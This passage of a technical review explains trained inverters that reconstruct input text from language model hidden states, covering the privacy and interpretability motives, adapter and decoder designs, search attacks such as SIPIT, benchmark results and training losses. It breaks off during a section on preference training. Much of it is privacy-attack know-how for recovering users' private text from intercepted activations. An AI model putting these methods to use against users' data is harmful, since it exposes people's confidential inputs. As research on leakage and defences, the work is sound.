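# Trained inverters that reconstruct input text from language model hidden states

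## Hidden states and what it means to invert them

A language model converts the text it receives into long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, and does all its computation on them. It produces one hidden state for each piece of the text at each stage of processing. An inverter is a second model, trained to estimate the original text from the hidden states at some point inside the first model, which researchers call the target model.

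One of the two reasons people build inverters is to learn what a hidden state holds. A person can't tell which sentence produced a hidden state by looking at its several thousand numbers, but can compare a reconstructed sentence with the original. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use reconstructed text this way in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, as a readout that a person can check before relying on it.

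The other reason is privacy. A company can split a model so that a user's device runs the first part and sends only hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models*, asked whether a dishonest company could recover the user's text from these hidden states. One accurate reconstruction is enough to show a leak, but a poor one is much weaker evidence that the text is safe, because the inverter may be at fault.

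### From text to hidden states

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts BERT, an older model with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, with Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has more than 120,000. The model then looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. In Llama 3 8B, each row has 4,096 numbers. Inversion is trivial at this stage because anyone who has the table can find the matching row and read off the token.

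The rows then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. Every token position keeps its own vector all the way up, and each layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Write h(i, l) for the vector at position i after layer l, and h(i, 0) for the vector before any layer, which is the row from the embedding matrix (some models also add a vector that marks the position). Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer computes:

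h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The term a(i, l) comes from attention, which mixes in information from the vectors at other positions. The term m(i, l) comes from the multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that works on position i alone. Applying the formula layer after layer gives a hidden state equal to the initial vector plus every update up to that layer, which is the form used in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026).

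The causal mask restricts attention at position i to the vectors at positions j ≤ i, in the notation of *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025). Designers use the mask because a model learns by predicting every next token of a text at once, and without it attention could draw on the tokens being predicted.

Suppose a tokenizer splits the sentence "The museum in Oslo opens at nine on Sunday mornings" into ten tokens, one per word. After layer 1, the vector at "Oslo" combines information from only the first four words. In layer 2, attention at "Oslo" draws on the layer-1 vectors at those same four positions, and none of them contains information from a later word. The same is true at every layer, so "Sunday" can never affect the state at "Oslo", which would be identical if the text had ended at that word.

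Only the state at the last position can hold information about all ten tokens. The model also uses this state to predict the eleventh token. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes how a final matrix converts the last token's state after the top layer into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

### Ten vectors or one

The task in formal terms is as follows. A text x consists of tokens x₁ to x_N. Given hidden states of the target model at layer l, an inverter g returns an estimate x̂ of the text. In full-sequence inversion, g receives the states of all positions:

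x̂ = g(h(1, l), h(2, l), …, h(N, l))

In single-state inversion it receives one vector, usually that of the last token:

x̂ = g(h(N, l))

For the museum sentence in Llama 3 8B, that means 40,960 numbers in the full-sequence setting and 4,096 in the single-state setting. Even the smaller set has far more capacity than the sentence needs. Choosing ten tokens from a vocabulary of 120,000 takes about 170 bits, and 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can hold more than 65,000 bits.

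How the information is arranged matters more. In the full-sequence setting, the fourth vector began as the row for "Oslo", and each layer only added to it. The vector also has the same position in the sequence as the word. An inverter therefore has ten fairly separate problems, each with a single token as its answer. In the last-state setting, the inverter has only one vector, which began as the row for "mornings". Information about the other nine words reached it only through attention, in whatever mixture helps the model continue the text, and the inverter must work out the words, their number and their order from that mixture.

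Inverters have recovered more text from the states of all positions than from the last token's state alone. Dong and colleagues trained an inverter on the states of all positions and reached a token F1 of 81.6 out of 100 on inputs of about 1,000 tokens. Token F1 combines the share of the true tokens that the inverter recovers with the share of its output that is correct. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, used only the last token's state and recovered roughly half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages. The two studies used different texts and scores, but the Rep2Text inputs were about a sixtieth of the length, so these differences can hardly explain the gap.

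A correct answer exists in both settings. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts have zero probability of giving the same last-token state, assuming a model with smooth components, random initial weights and ordinary gradient training. Someone could still build such a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding row. The researchers tested 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. But distinct states can lie close together, and the theorem does not give a practical way to recover the text from a state, so a reconstruction can fail even though a correct answer exists.

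### Training an inverter and searching for the input

Someone with a copy of the target model can attempt inversion without a trained inverter. They run a candidate text through the model, compare its hidden states with the observed ones, and keep changing the candidate until the states match. This method, called search-based inversion, looks for the text x′ whose hidden states are closest to those of the original text x.

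Trying every possible text is infeasible. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, point out that the number of candidates grows exponentially with length and exceeds 10⁵⁰ for ten tokens from a vocabulary of 120,000. If the states at all positions are available, however, the text can be recovered one token at a time, because the causal mask makes each state depend only on the tokens up to its position. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and the prompt "a b". The state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so it takes at most three trials to identify that token as a. With a in place, it takes at most three more trials at position 2 to identify the next token as b.

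Recovering N tokens therefore takes at most N times as many trials as there are tokens in the vocabulary, or 1.2 million for the museum sentence. SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built on this idea, also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On the small model GPT-2, it recovered 20-token prompts without an error in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

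In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) adjusted a free vector at each position until it reproduced the observed state, and only then looked for the nearest real token. Allowing more steps and candidates raised the share of ten-token prompts they recovered exactly from 66.9% to 97.5%, but recovery then took 27.5 seconds per token.

A trained inverter shifts computation from inversion to training. Its builder runs many texts through the target model, stores each text with its hidden states, and adjusts the inverter until it assigns high probability to the right text for each set of states. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, describe this as amortising the search into the weights of a network. Training the single-state inverter in Rep2Text took seven hours on two data-centre GPUs. Inverting each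 new state then takes no more computation than generating a sentence. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, make the same distinction in research on images, between optimising afresh for every target and learning an inverse mapping once.

The choice between these searches and a trained inverter depends largely on what data and access a person has. The searches need the target model's weights and the state at every position. A trained inverter needs only pairs of texts and states, so it suits an outsider who can query the model but can't see its weights. It also suits the single-state setting, where the step-by-step search can't begin because there is no separate state for position 1. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

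A trained inverter's output is a guess that depends on the texts in its training set, and a fluent wrong guess looks just like a right one. A search, by contrast, can test its answer by running it through the target model and comparing the hidden states. Słowikowski and Majewski found that the accumulated mismatch differed by about ten orders of magnitude between correct and incorrect recoveries, so a failure was obvious even without the original text.

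A simpler kind of search compares the observed state with a stored bank of candidate texts and returns the closest match, so it cannot return a text outside the bank. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) includes attacks of this type alongside a trained inverter for GPT-2, which needs no bank because it predicts the tokens directly from one last-token state.

### Sentence embeddings and output probabilities

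Much of the literature on inversion concerns sentence embeddings, which are easy to confuse with hidden states because they are computed from them. As Song and Raghunathan describe, an embedding model computes a hidden state for each token, then averages these or keeps the last one to produce a single vector. Training pulls the vectors of related sentences together and pushes unrelated ones apart. The resulting vector summarizes the sentence's meaning, which helps a search engine find documents on the same subject as a query.

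Li, Xu and Song (2023) observe in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* that averaging could in principle give two different sentences the same vector. Morris and colleagues treat such collisions as rare enough to ignore.

A hidden state inside a language model provides input to the layers above it. It is trained only to help with prediction, not to summarise the text. Dong and colleagues argue that this makes hidden states harder to invert than sentence embeddings, because the features of hidden states relate less directly to meaning and become more abstract in deep layers. The argument is strongest for a single state. The states of all positions together provide a vector for every token, which Słowikowski and Majewski call a richer signal than one pooled embedding.

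Inverters can also reconstruct text from output probabilities. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) trains a system to recover a prompt from the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token. The model computes these probabilities from the last token's top-layer state by a fixed calculation, so they cannot contain more information about the prompt than that state does. They may still be easier for an outsider to get, because some commercial services return probabilities but keep hidden states private.

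*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) uses a linear map to compress a model's probability vectors without loss. This is possible because the vectors have as many entries as the vocabulary but occupy a space of far fewer dimensions. With the compressed vectors, the inverter can use probabilities from several steps of generation instead of one.

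### A short history

The first results came in 2020, when Song and Raghunathan trained classifiers to predict from a sentence embedding which words the sentence contained. The classifiers recovered 50% to 70% of the words, but not their order. Song and Raghunathan left recovering exact sequences as an open problem and suggested language modelling as a promising direction.

Li and colleagues noted in 2023 that a set of words loses repeated words and cannot distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice", so they trained the language model GPT-2 to write out the whole sentence from its embedding. Even when they ignored word order in scoring, their generator reached a token F1 of 53 to 63 on a set of chat sentences, depending on the embedding model, while the better of the two older methods reached 36 to 41.

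Later that year Morris and colleagues introduced Vec2Text, which added repeated correction. The system guesses the text, computes the embedding of its guess, compares that with the target embedding and revises the guess, then repeats the process. Its first guesses reproduced none of the 32-token test passages exactly, but after 50 rounds of correction, with a search over several alternatives at each round, it reproduced 92%. The method has held up fairly well since. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the test with one round of correction and reported a token F1 of 79, compared with the original 80. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) uses only Vec2Text to evaluate commercial embedding models.

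In 2024, Wan and colleagues tried to recover input text from the internal layers of large language models. Their first method, which needed no training, matched each hidden state to the most similar row of the embedding matrix. It worked in shallow layers but failed in deep ones. At layer 30 of Llama 2 7B, it scored only 0.26 on ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained a network, Embed Parrot, to convert deep states back into the vectors that enter the first layer, and the score rose to 0.66. In 2025, Dong and colleagues extended full-sequence inversion to much longer inputs. Using the target model's weights and a search, they recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B with a token F1 of 86.88.

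Rep2Text appeared in late 2025 and applied trained inversion to the last token's state alone. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues retrained Vec2Text for this setting. On Wikipedia passages of up to 32 tokens, with Mistral 7B as the target model, Vec2Text reached a token F1 of 0.31, against 0.42 for Rep2Text, and 50 rounds of correction did not improve its score. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a last-token state gives the corrector less information to work with than a sentence embedding does. That is plausible, but they trained Vec2Text for ten passes over their data, where its inventors had used a hundred, and the shorter training may explain some of the gap.

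Ordinary training gives every token of the original text the same weight, so in 2026 Zhao and colleagues added a training stage that rewards an inverter for keeping names and numbers.

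## How inverters are built

Inverters turn vectors into words, and their designs differ mainly in how complex their trained components are. The simplest apply a single matrix to the hidden states. Most of the recent ones pass the hidden states to a pretrained language model, called the decoder, which can already write fluent text. An adapter usually converts the hidden states into soft tokens, vectors that take the place of word embeddings at the decoder's input.

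### Matrices and lookups

The target model already contains a matrix, its output head, that scores every vocabulary entry as the next token. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the output head to a state from a lower layer and requires no training. In Llama 3 8B, it turns one state of 4,096 numbers into about 128,000 scores. The tuned lens, from 2023, adds a trained linear map for each layer, which first converts that layer's states into the form the output head normally receives.

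Neither helps much with inversion, because the output head scores the next token. At "Oslo" in the museum sentence, a good prediction is a word that could follow "The museum in Oslo", such as "opens", but an inverter has to recover "Oslo".

A linear probe has the same shape as the logit lens but a different goal. Its builder trains a new matrix for each layer to predict the token at the state's own position:

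scores = W(l) · h(i, l) + b(l)

For Llama 3 8B, W(l) has 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 524 million weights per layer. To invert ten states, the probe multiplies each by the same matrix and takes the highest-scoring token. It treats each position separately, so it can't use the state at "opens" to resolve uncertainty about "Oslo". Given only the last token's state, a probe can predict which words occur in the text, as Song and Raghunathan's classifiers did for sentence embeddings, but not their order.

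Wan and colleagues' Embed Parrot replaced the single matrix with a transformer. It takes N deep states from Llama 2 7B, each a vector of 4,096 numbers, and estimates the N vectors of the same size that entered the first layer. The transformer outputs only vectors, so a fixed lookup turns each one into a word by finding the closest of the 32,000 rows in the embedding matrix. If an estimate is closest to the wrong row, the lookup returns the wrong word, even if the sentence then makes no sense. Later designs replaced the lookup with a language model, which is more likely to choose words that fit together.

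### An encoder-decoder

Dong and colleagues treat inversion as translation from hidden states into text. Their inverter uses T5-base, a pretrained model with about 220 million parameters. Its encoder processes the whole input at once, and its decoder generates the output one token at a time.

T5-base works with vectors of 768 numbers, so a projection module converts each state to that width. For the museum sentence, a 10 × 4,096 array becomes 10 × 768. The encoder combines information across these ten vectors and outputs ten new ones of the same width. Each time the decoder generates a token, it draws on all ten encoder outputs through cross-attention, which is attention from one sequence to another.

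The encoder has an advantage over a probe because it has no causal mask. It can combine states in both directions, so it can use later states as extra evidence about an earlier word. For example, the state at "Sunday" can contain information about the earlier word "Oslo".

Dong and colleagues report that the projection module improved the F1 score by 32.81% on states from the middle layer of GPT-2. The smallest GPT-2 has states of 768 numbers, the same width as T5's inputs. If they used that version, the gain can't have come from matching the widths. More likely, the module helped because T5's encoder learned in pretraining to process word embeddings, and raw hidden states are very different from those even at the same width.

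An inverter of this kind stops when its decoder generates an end marker, so its output can have more or fewer tokens than there are hidden states. Dong and colleagues found that, on long prompts, the output sometimes left out whole sentences, especially from the middle or the end. Their search-based attacks produced a token for every position but sometimes included a stray word from another language.

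The decoder is also limited to its own vocabulary, which differs from the target model's. In one failure, the inverter reconstructed a request for a database query but filled the accompanying table with T5's marker for unknown characters. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training and test texts. The vocabulary may also be a cause, since a tokenizer produces that marker for characters it has no entry for.

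### One vector into sixteen soft tokens

Rep2Text reconstructs text from the last token's state alone. It expands that state into several soft tokens and feeds them to a language model whose weights stay frozen. The idea comes from vision-language models such as LLaVA, which feed image features into a language model in much the same way.

Let h be the last token's state, d its width, d′ the width of the decoder's embeddings and k the number of soft tokens. The adapter computes:

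u = GELU(W₁ · LN(h) + b₁)

v = W₂ · u + b₂

[v₁; …; v_k] = reshape(v, k, d′)

s_i = LN(W_s · h + g_i · v_i), for i = 1, …, k

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector so that its entries have a standard mean and spread. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The first two lines are an ordinary two-layer network. In the last line, W_s · h is the skip path, which carries the original state around that network. The gate g_i is a single trained number that sets how much of the network's output to add.

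When Llama 3.1 8B is both target model and decoder, d and d′ are both 4,096. For a 16-token passage, W₁ reduces the normalised state from 4,096 numbers to 2,048. W₂ expands these to 65,536, which the adapter reshapes into 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The adapter then multiplies each vector by its gate, adds the original state and normalises the sum. W_s passes the state through unchanged here because the two widths match. When they differ, W_s is a trained matrix that converts the state from one width to the other.

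The result is 16 soft tokens. If every gate were zero, they would all be copies of the same normalised state, so all the differences between them come from the two-layer network. The decoder receives the soft tokens, followed by the embeddings of a system prompt and a user prompt, and generates its reconstruction. In this example the adapter has about 143 million weights, less than 2% of the decoder's eight billion.

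When Zhao and colleagues varied the number of soft tokens, k, on 16-token texts, scores rose as k increased from 1 to 16 and fell at 32. Making the adapter's hidden layer up to sixteen times wider raised ROUGE-1 slightly but changed little else. Perhaps each soft token represents roughly one word of the text, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that. Zhao and colleagues therefore set k to the input length and trained a separate adapter for each length they studied. Someone who intercepts a single state usually won't know the text's length, and would have to guess it or build an adapter for a maximum length.

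Long inputs also make this adapter large, because W₂ needs a separate block of weights for each soft token. For 256-token texts, the decoder was Llama 3.2 3B, which has a width of 3,072, and W₂ alone has about 1.2 billion weights, more than a third of the decoder's size.

Zhao and colleagues also tried tuning the decoder with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains small matrices to add to them. ROUGE-1 rose by only 0.03, and some of that gain may have come from the 960,000 additional texts used to train the tuned version. They concluded that the adapter contributes most to the reconstruction, and kept the decoder frozen in their other experiments.

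### Context slots and learned queries

The adapter in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (September 2026) also starts from one last-token state, but it produces soft tokens by cross-attention. Zhao and colleagues took it from their earlier system, the Universal Activation Verbalizer, where they had adapted it from the Q-Former, a component for connecting images to language models.

The adapter first expands the state into eight vectors, called context slots:

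C = LN(reshape(W_c · h + b_c, 8, d′))

It also holds 64 learned queries, the rows of a matrix Q. These are trained vectors that start out the same for every input text. Two layers then update them, each in two steps:

Q′ = Q + MHA(LN(Q), LN(C), LN(C))

Q″ = Q′ + FFN(LN(Q′))

MHA is multi-head attention, here with eight heads. For each query, it computes a set of weights over the eight context slots and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the query. FFN is a small network that processes each query separately. The second layer takes the first layer's output as input, and a final normalisation gives the soft tokens.

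When Llama 3.1 8B decodes its own states, W_c expands each state's 4,096 numbers to 32,768, which form an 8 × 4,096 array. The queries form a 64 × 4,096 array and keep that shape through both layers. The 64 resulting soft tokens go in front of a fixed question, "What does this representation encode?", and the decoder writes its reconstruction after the question. Zhao and colleagues train LoRA matrices in the decoder together with the adapter.

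The eight slots let each of the 64 queries take a different mix of vectors. Attention weights sum to one, so a single slot would always have a weight of one, and every query would receive the same addition.

At a width of 4,096, each extra soft token adds only one query of 4,096 numbers to the cross-attention adapter, whereas it adds 2,048 × 4,096 weights, or about 8.4 million, to Rep2Text's adapter. But the cross-attention adapter is already large. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights at this width, roughly what Rep2Text's adapter would need for 64 soft tokens.

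The number of soft tokens is fixed at 64, so one adapter can handle texts of any length up to the 64-token limit. Rep2Text got worse when it had twice as many soft tokens as text tokens, and it's not clear whether the cross-attention adapter has the same weakness. Neither paper compares the two adapters on the same hidden states.

### A copy of the target model as decoder

If the decoder is a copy of the target model, the hidden states already have the right width and need no adapter. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) took the states of all positions after layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and inserted them at the input of a second Llama 3.1 8B. For a text of N words, this N × 4,096 array replaces the usual word embeddings, and the second model writes out the text.

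An unmodified copy of the model is designed to take word embeddings as input, not layer-15 hidden states, so the copy itself has to be trained. Li and colleagues added LoRA matrices to its attention layers, multilayer perceptrons and output head, and trained these matrices to reproduce the original text.

BLEU scores the reconstructions from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the original text in runs of one to four words. On short factual texts unlike those in training, the inverter reached 95.46. The same design reached 95.88 with Ministral 8B as both target and decoder. The reconstruction of the fragment "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" had only one error, a capital letter at the start.

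Li and colleagues also tried the single-state version, in which the last token's state replaces the embedding of one placeholder token. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and decoder, BLEU fell to 6.47. The inverter often reproduced the type of statement but got the names wrong. For example, it replaced Pizza Hut Park with "Toyota Center" and changed the year to 2007. Because the decoder and tuning method were essentially the same in both versions, the drop in BLEU is a fairly direct measure of how much harder the single-state setting is.

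Using a copy of the target model as the inverter requires the target's weights, which an outsider often doesn't have, and makes the inverter as large as the target. Dong and colleagues' T5-base inverter needs only the hidden states and is less than a thirtieth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

### A first guess and repeated corrections

All the inverters above generate their text once, without revising it. Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues designed for sentence embeddings, uses two trained models, both based on T5-base. The first generates an initial guess at the text from the embedding, and the second, called the corrector, revises that guess as many times as the user wants.

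For its first guess, Vec2Text expands the vector into a short sequence, as Rep2Text does. A small network turns it into 16 vectors of 768 numbers, and T5 processes these and writes a text, x̂(0). The system then runs this text through the target model to get its state, h(0), and compares it with the observed state h. Each round of correction computes:

x̂(t + 1) = corrector(h, h(t), h − h(t), x̂(t))

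The corrector receives the observed state, the state of the current guess, the difference between them, and the guess itself. It expands each of the three vectors into 16 vectors and appends the embeddings of the guessed tokens, so the encoder processes 58 vectors for a ten-token guess. Every round requires another run of the target model, whereas the other inverters in this section need the target model only while they are being built.

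Correction greatly improved reconstruction from sentence embeddings, but Zhao and colleagues found no such benefit for last-token states. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target model, 50 rounds of correction lowered ROUGE-1 on Wikipedia passages from 0.37 to 0.35. Scores on clinical text also fell slightly.

In one example, the input was a short biography of the actor Phil LaMarr, born on January 24, 1967. Vec2Text's first guess described an actor called David A. Smith, born on December 16, 1964. After 50 rounds of correction, the birth date was August 24, 1964, which has the correct day of the month, but the actor was still called David A. Smith.

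Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reason is poorer feedback from last-token states. The feedback is the difference h − h(t), which the corrector uses to work out what is wrong with the guess. Suppose the guess for the museum sentence is "The gallery in Bergen opens at nine on Sunday mornings". Related sentences have similar embeddings, so changing "Bergen" to "Oslo" should bring the guess's embedding closer to the target. The remaining difference then gives the corrector some information about what still needs to change.

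A last-token state is mainly used to predict the next token, and similar words could follow "Sunday mornings" in either sentence. Changing the city may barely change the state, or may change it in a way that depends on the rest of the sentence. A guess can therefore have most of the right words without its state being much closer to the target.

Zhao and colleagues offer their explanation only as a possibility and don't measure how distances between states relate to differences between texts. They report that the corrector's training had converged, which makes the short training a less likely cause of this failure.

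### The size and family of the decoder

Two studies of single-state inversion tested whether a larger language model makes a better decoder and reached different conclusions. A larger model might do better because it writes better and has more facts to draw on. The table shows how each decoder scored in the two studies before any training that rewards better reconstructions.

| Decoder | Rep2Text, frozen decoder (ROUGE-1) | *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tuned decoder (question score) |
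|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | – | 0.348 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 | – |
| Qwen3 4B | – | 0.389 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.48 | – |
| Mistral Small 24B | – | highest of the four |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.47 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.51 | – |

Rep2Text gave every decoder the same layer-10 states from Mistral 7B and trained only the adapter. The 3B and 8B Llama decoders did equally well, and a 72B Qwen decoder did no better. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the decoder's family matters more than its scale.

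The evidence that scale matters little is fairly good up to 8B, where two models of the same family tie, but weaker for the Qwen models. The 32B decoder trained in batches about twice as large as those of the other two Qwen decoders, so it received about half as many updates on the same data, which may explain why it came last. Its gap to the 14B model is also only slightly larger than the sampling error on 1,000 test texts. The 72B model beat both smaller Qwen models.

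Every Llama decoder was smaller than every Qwen decoder, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of model family from any disadvantage of large frozen decoders. Family is the likelier explanation, because size made no consistent difference within either family.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, decoders reconstructed text from layer-31 states of Llama 3.1 8B. Zhao and colleagues scored the reconstructions by how well a separate model could use them alone to answer two questions about the original text, one on its gist and one on a detail. The score rose with each increase in decoder size from 0.6B to 24B parameters, as did the overlap in names and numbers between the reconstruction and the original. They also noticed that larger decoders memorised the training texts more readily, which made training more sensitive to its settings.

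These gains aren't purely due to size either. Only the step from 0.6B to 4B stayed within one model family, and it added 0.041. The step from 4B to 8B added 0.069, but it also replaced a Qwen decoder with the target model itself, which may be better at decoding its own states. Rep2Text found no such advantage when it compared Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B as decoders of the 3B model's states, but it kept the decoder frozen.

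The most obvious difference between the two set-ups is whether the decoder is tuned. A frozen decoder cannot adapt to the soft tokens, so the adapter must produce vectors that the decoder can already interpret. If the adapter is the bottleneck, the extra capacity of a 72B model may help little. A tuned decoder can change how it interprets the soft tokens, and a larger one has more capacity to do so, as well as larger LoRA matrices.

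But tuning may not be the whole explanation, because it added little in Rep2Text. The studies also used different adapters, layers and scores. Rep2Text inverted 16-token Wikipedia passages, while the later study used texts of up to 64 tokens from six sources, including news, scientific papers and chat messages. The smallest decoder in Rep2Text had 3 billion parameters, so the study would have missed any improvement from enlarging a very small decoder to a moderate size.

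A small decoder can match a much larger one on ROUGE-1. On last-token states from Llama 3.1 8B, T5-base, used as the first-guess model of Vec2Text, scored 0.37, while Rep2Text scored 0.36 with a frozen decoder more than sixty times as large. Rep2Text had the higher token F1, at 0.39 against 0.29.

Li and colleagues found that T5-base also decoded a single state better than a tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with a BLEU of 13.34 against 6.47. They suggest that the encoder-decoder design may be the reason, but the two inverters also received the state in different forms. The code they used for T5 expands the state into 16 vectors by default, while Llama received it as one inserted vector. This difference could account for much of the gap, since Rep2Text did worst with few soft tokens.

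Further training can reverse the order. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, four rounds of training that rewarded better reconstructions raised the 4B decoder's score to 0.624 on Llama 3.1 8B's states, slightly above the 8B decoder's 0.608. On states from Mistral Small 24B, a 4B decoder reached 0.638 after five rounds, while the 24B model decoding its own states reached 0.587 after four. The model that graded these reconstructions also supplied the training rewards, so some of the improvement may be adaptation to that grader. Separating the effects of size and tuning would require training frozen and tuned decoders of several sizes from one family on the same states, which neither study did.

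## How inverters are trained

Most inverters first learn by supervised reconstruction, in which the original text is the correct answer. In 2026 researchers added training that doesn't require the original wording and instead rewards text that preserves the original's content or matches the hidden state.

### Making the training pairs

Training an inverter requires no manual annotation, because the text that produced each hidden state serves as its label. The target model's weights stay frozen, so each state needs to be computed only once.

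For Rep2Text, Zhao and colleagues cut 640,000 passages of 16 tokens each from Wikipedia articles and stored the last token's hidden state for each passage. Each state is 4,096 16-bit numbers, so the full set takes up about 5 gigabytes. Full-sequence inversion of the same passages would need 16 times as much storage, because it uses the state of every token. The passage-state pairs work for only one layer of one target model, so inverting another layer requires storing new states and training a new adapter.

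*Faithful Activation Verbalization* used fewer but more varied texts: 165,760 from six sources. Training drew equally on each source, so texts from the smallest one came up almost twice in each pass. The researchers also searched for near-duplicates, which they defined as texts whose five-word sequences overlapped by 87.5% or more. When a training text nearly matched a test text, they prioritised keeping the test text, because an inverter could otherwise have scored well by repeating a memorised text.

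### The loss on one token

Supervised training raises the probability that the inverter gives to each correct token. For a text of N tokens, the cross-entropy loss is:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(x_t | s, x₁, …, x_(t−1))

Here s stands for the soft tokens and the fixed prompt, and the logarithm is natural. The inverter in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* also has to predict an end marker.

The earlier tokens in the formula come from the original text, even where the inverter would have chosen different ones. This is called teacher forcing. For example, to predict the fourth word of the museum sentence, the decoder always receives "The museum in". Training is fast because the decoder can process all positions at once. But in use, the decoder has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. If it starts with "The gallery", it has to finish a sentence whose opening already conflicts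 with the hidden state, which teacher forcing doesn't train it to do.

Suppose the decoder gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.2. The loss at that position is −log 0.2, or 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.97, the loss falls to 0.03. It keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, which encourages extreme confidence on the training texts. Rep2Text counters this with label smoothing, which moves a small share ε of the target probability from the correct token to the whole vocabulary V:

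target(v) = (1 − ε) · [v = x_t] + ε / |V|

loss at t = −Σ target(v) · log p(v)

The square bracket equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for any other, and ε is 0.075. With a toy vocabulary of "Oslo", "Bergen", "London" and "the", the target is about 0.944 for "Oslo" and 0.019 for each of the others. If the decoder gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.97 and splits the rest equally, the smoothed loss is 0.29. If it gives "Oslo" 0.9999, the smoothed loss rises to 0.58, although the plain loss is almost zero. With a real vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each wrong token has a target below one in a million, and the smoothed loss is lowest when the correct token has a probability of about 0.925. Zhao and colleagues use smoothing to help the inverter with unseen states, but report no run without it.

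They also trained an inverter on hidden states paired with unrelated texts. Its training loss was 3.08, compared with 1.33 for correct pairs. If these figures exclude the smoothing term, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 5% and 26% for the correct token. Assigning equal probability to all 128,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.8. Most of the drop from 11.8 to 1.33 therefore comes from the decoder's knowledge of English and of the preceding words, and the hidden state accounts for the drop from 3.08 to 1.33.

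### More data or more trainable weights

To measure the effect of training set size, Zhao and colleagues trained Rep2Text adapters on five sets ranging from 10,000 to 640,000 passages. Every measure improved with each increase. BERTScore, which uses another model's embeddings to compare two texts, rose from 0.636 with the smallest set to 0.798 with the largest. The last doubling, from 320,000 passages to 640,000, added only 0.016 to BERTScore and raised token F1 from 0.477 to 0.505.

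Some of the improvement with larger training sets may come from longer training rather than from new texts. The run with the smallest set made 15 passes over its data, for 150,000 examples in total, while the run with the largest set made three passes, for 1.92 million.

Tuning the decoder as well took another 12 hours and added only 0.03 to ROUGE-1. It also added 0.05 to ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, and 0.04 to ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. The tuning used extra passages, which could plausibly explain much of these gains, since the last doubling of the data had raised token F1 by 0.028 with a frozen decoder.

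### Why a name counts no more than a comma

The cross-entropy formula gives every token the same weight, 1/N, so doubling the probability of a comma from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling the probability of "Oslo" from 0.04 to 0.08. The first improvement doesn't help someone who wants to know which museum the text was about.

Training applies a stronger correction when the inverter gives the correct token a low probability, which often happens with names because they are hard to predict. But an unexpected adverb gets the same correction as an equally unexpected name. Under teacher forcing, the loss also scores each token given the correct preceding tokens, so it never measures whether a complete reconstruction keeps the facts a reader would need.

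### Preference training, step by step

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues added a stage that compares complete reconstructions. They call the whole method Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization (AVPO). It starts with an inverter that has already had supervised training and keeps a frozen copy of it for reference.

For each training state, the inverter generates eight candidate reconstructions. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, answers a gist question and a detail question from each candidate alone, then grades the answers from 0 to 4 against the original text. Dividing by 4 gives a gist score G and a detail score D. A rule-based score A, the anchor F1, measures the overlap in proper nouns and numbers. The reward is:

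R = 0.35 · G + 0.35 · D + 0.30 · A

One candidate for the museum sentence, "The gallery in Oslo opens at nine every Sunday", keeps all three anchors (Oslo, nine and Sunday). If its gist score is 0.75 and the detail question asks for the city, its detail score is 1 and its reward is 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.30 × 1, or 0.91. Another candidate, "The museum in Bergen opens at ten on Sunday", shares more ordinary words with the original but keeps only one anchor, Sunday. With a gist score of 0.5 and a detail score of 0, its reward is 0.28.

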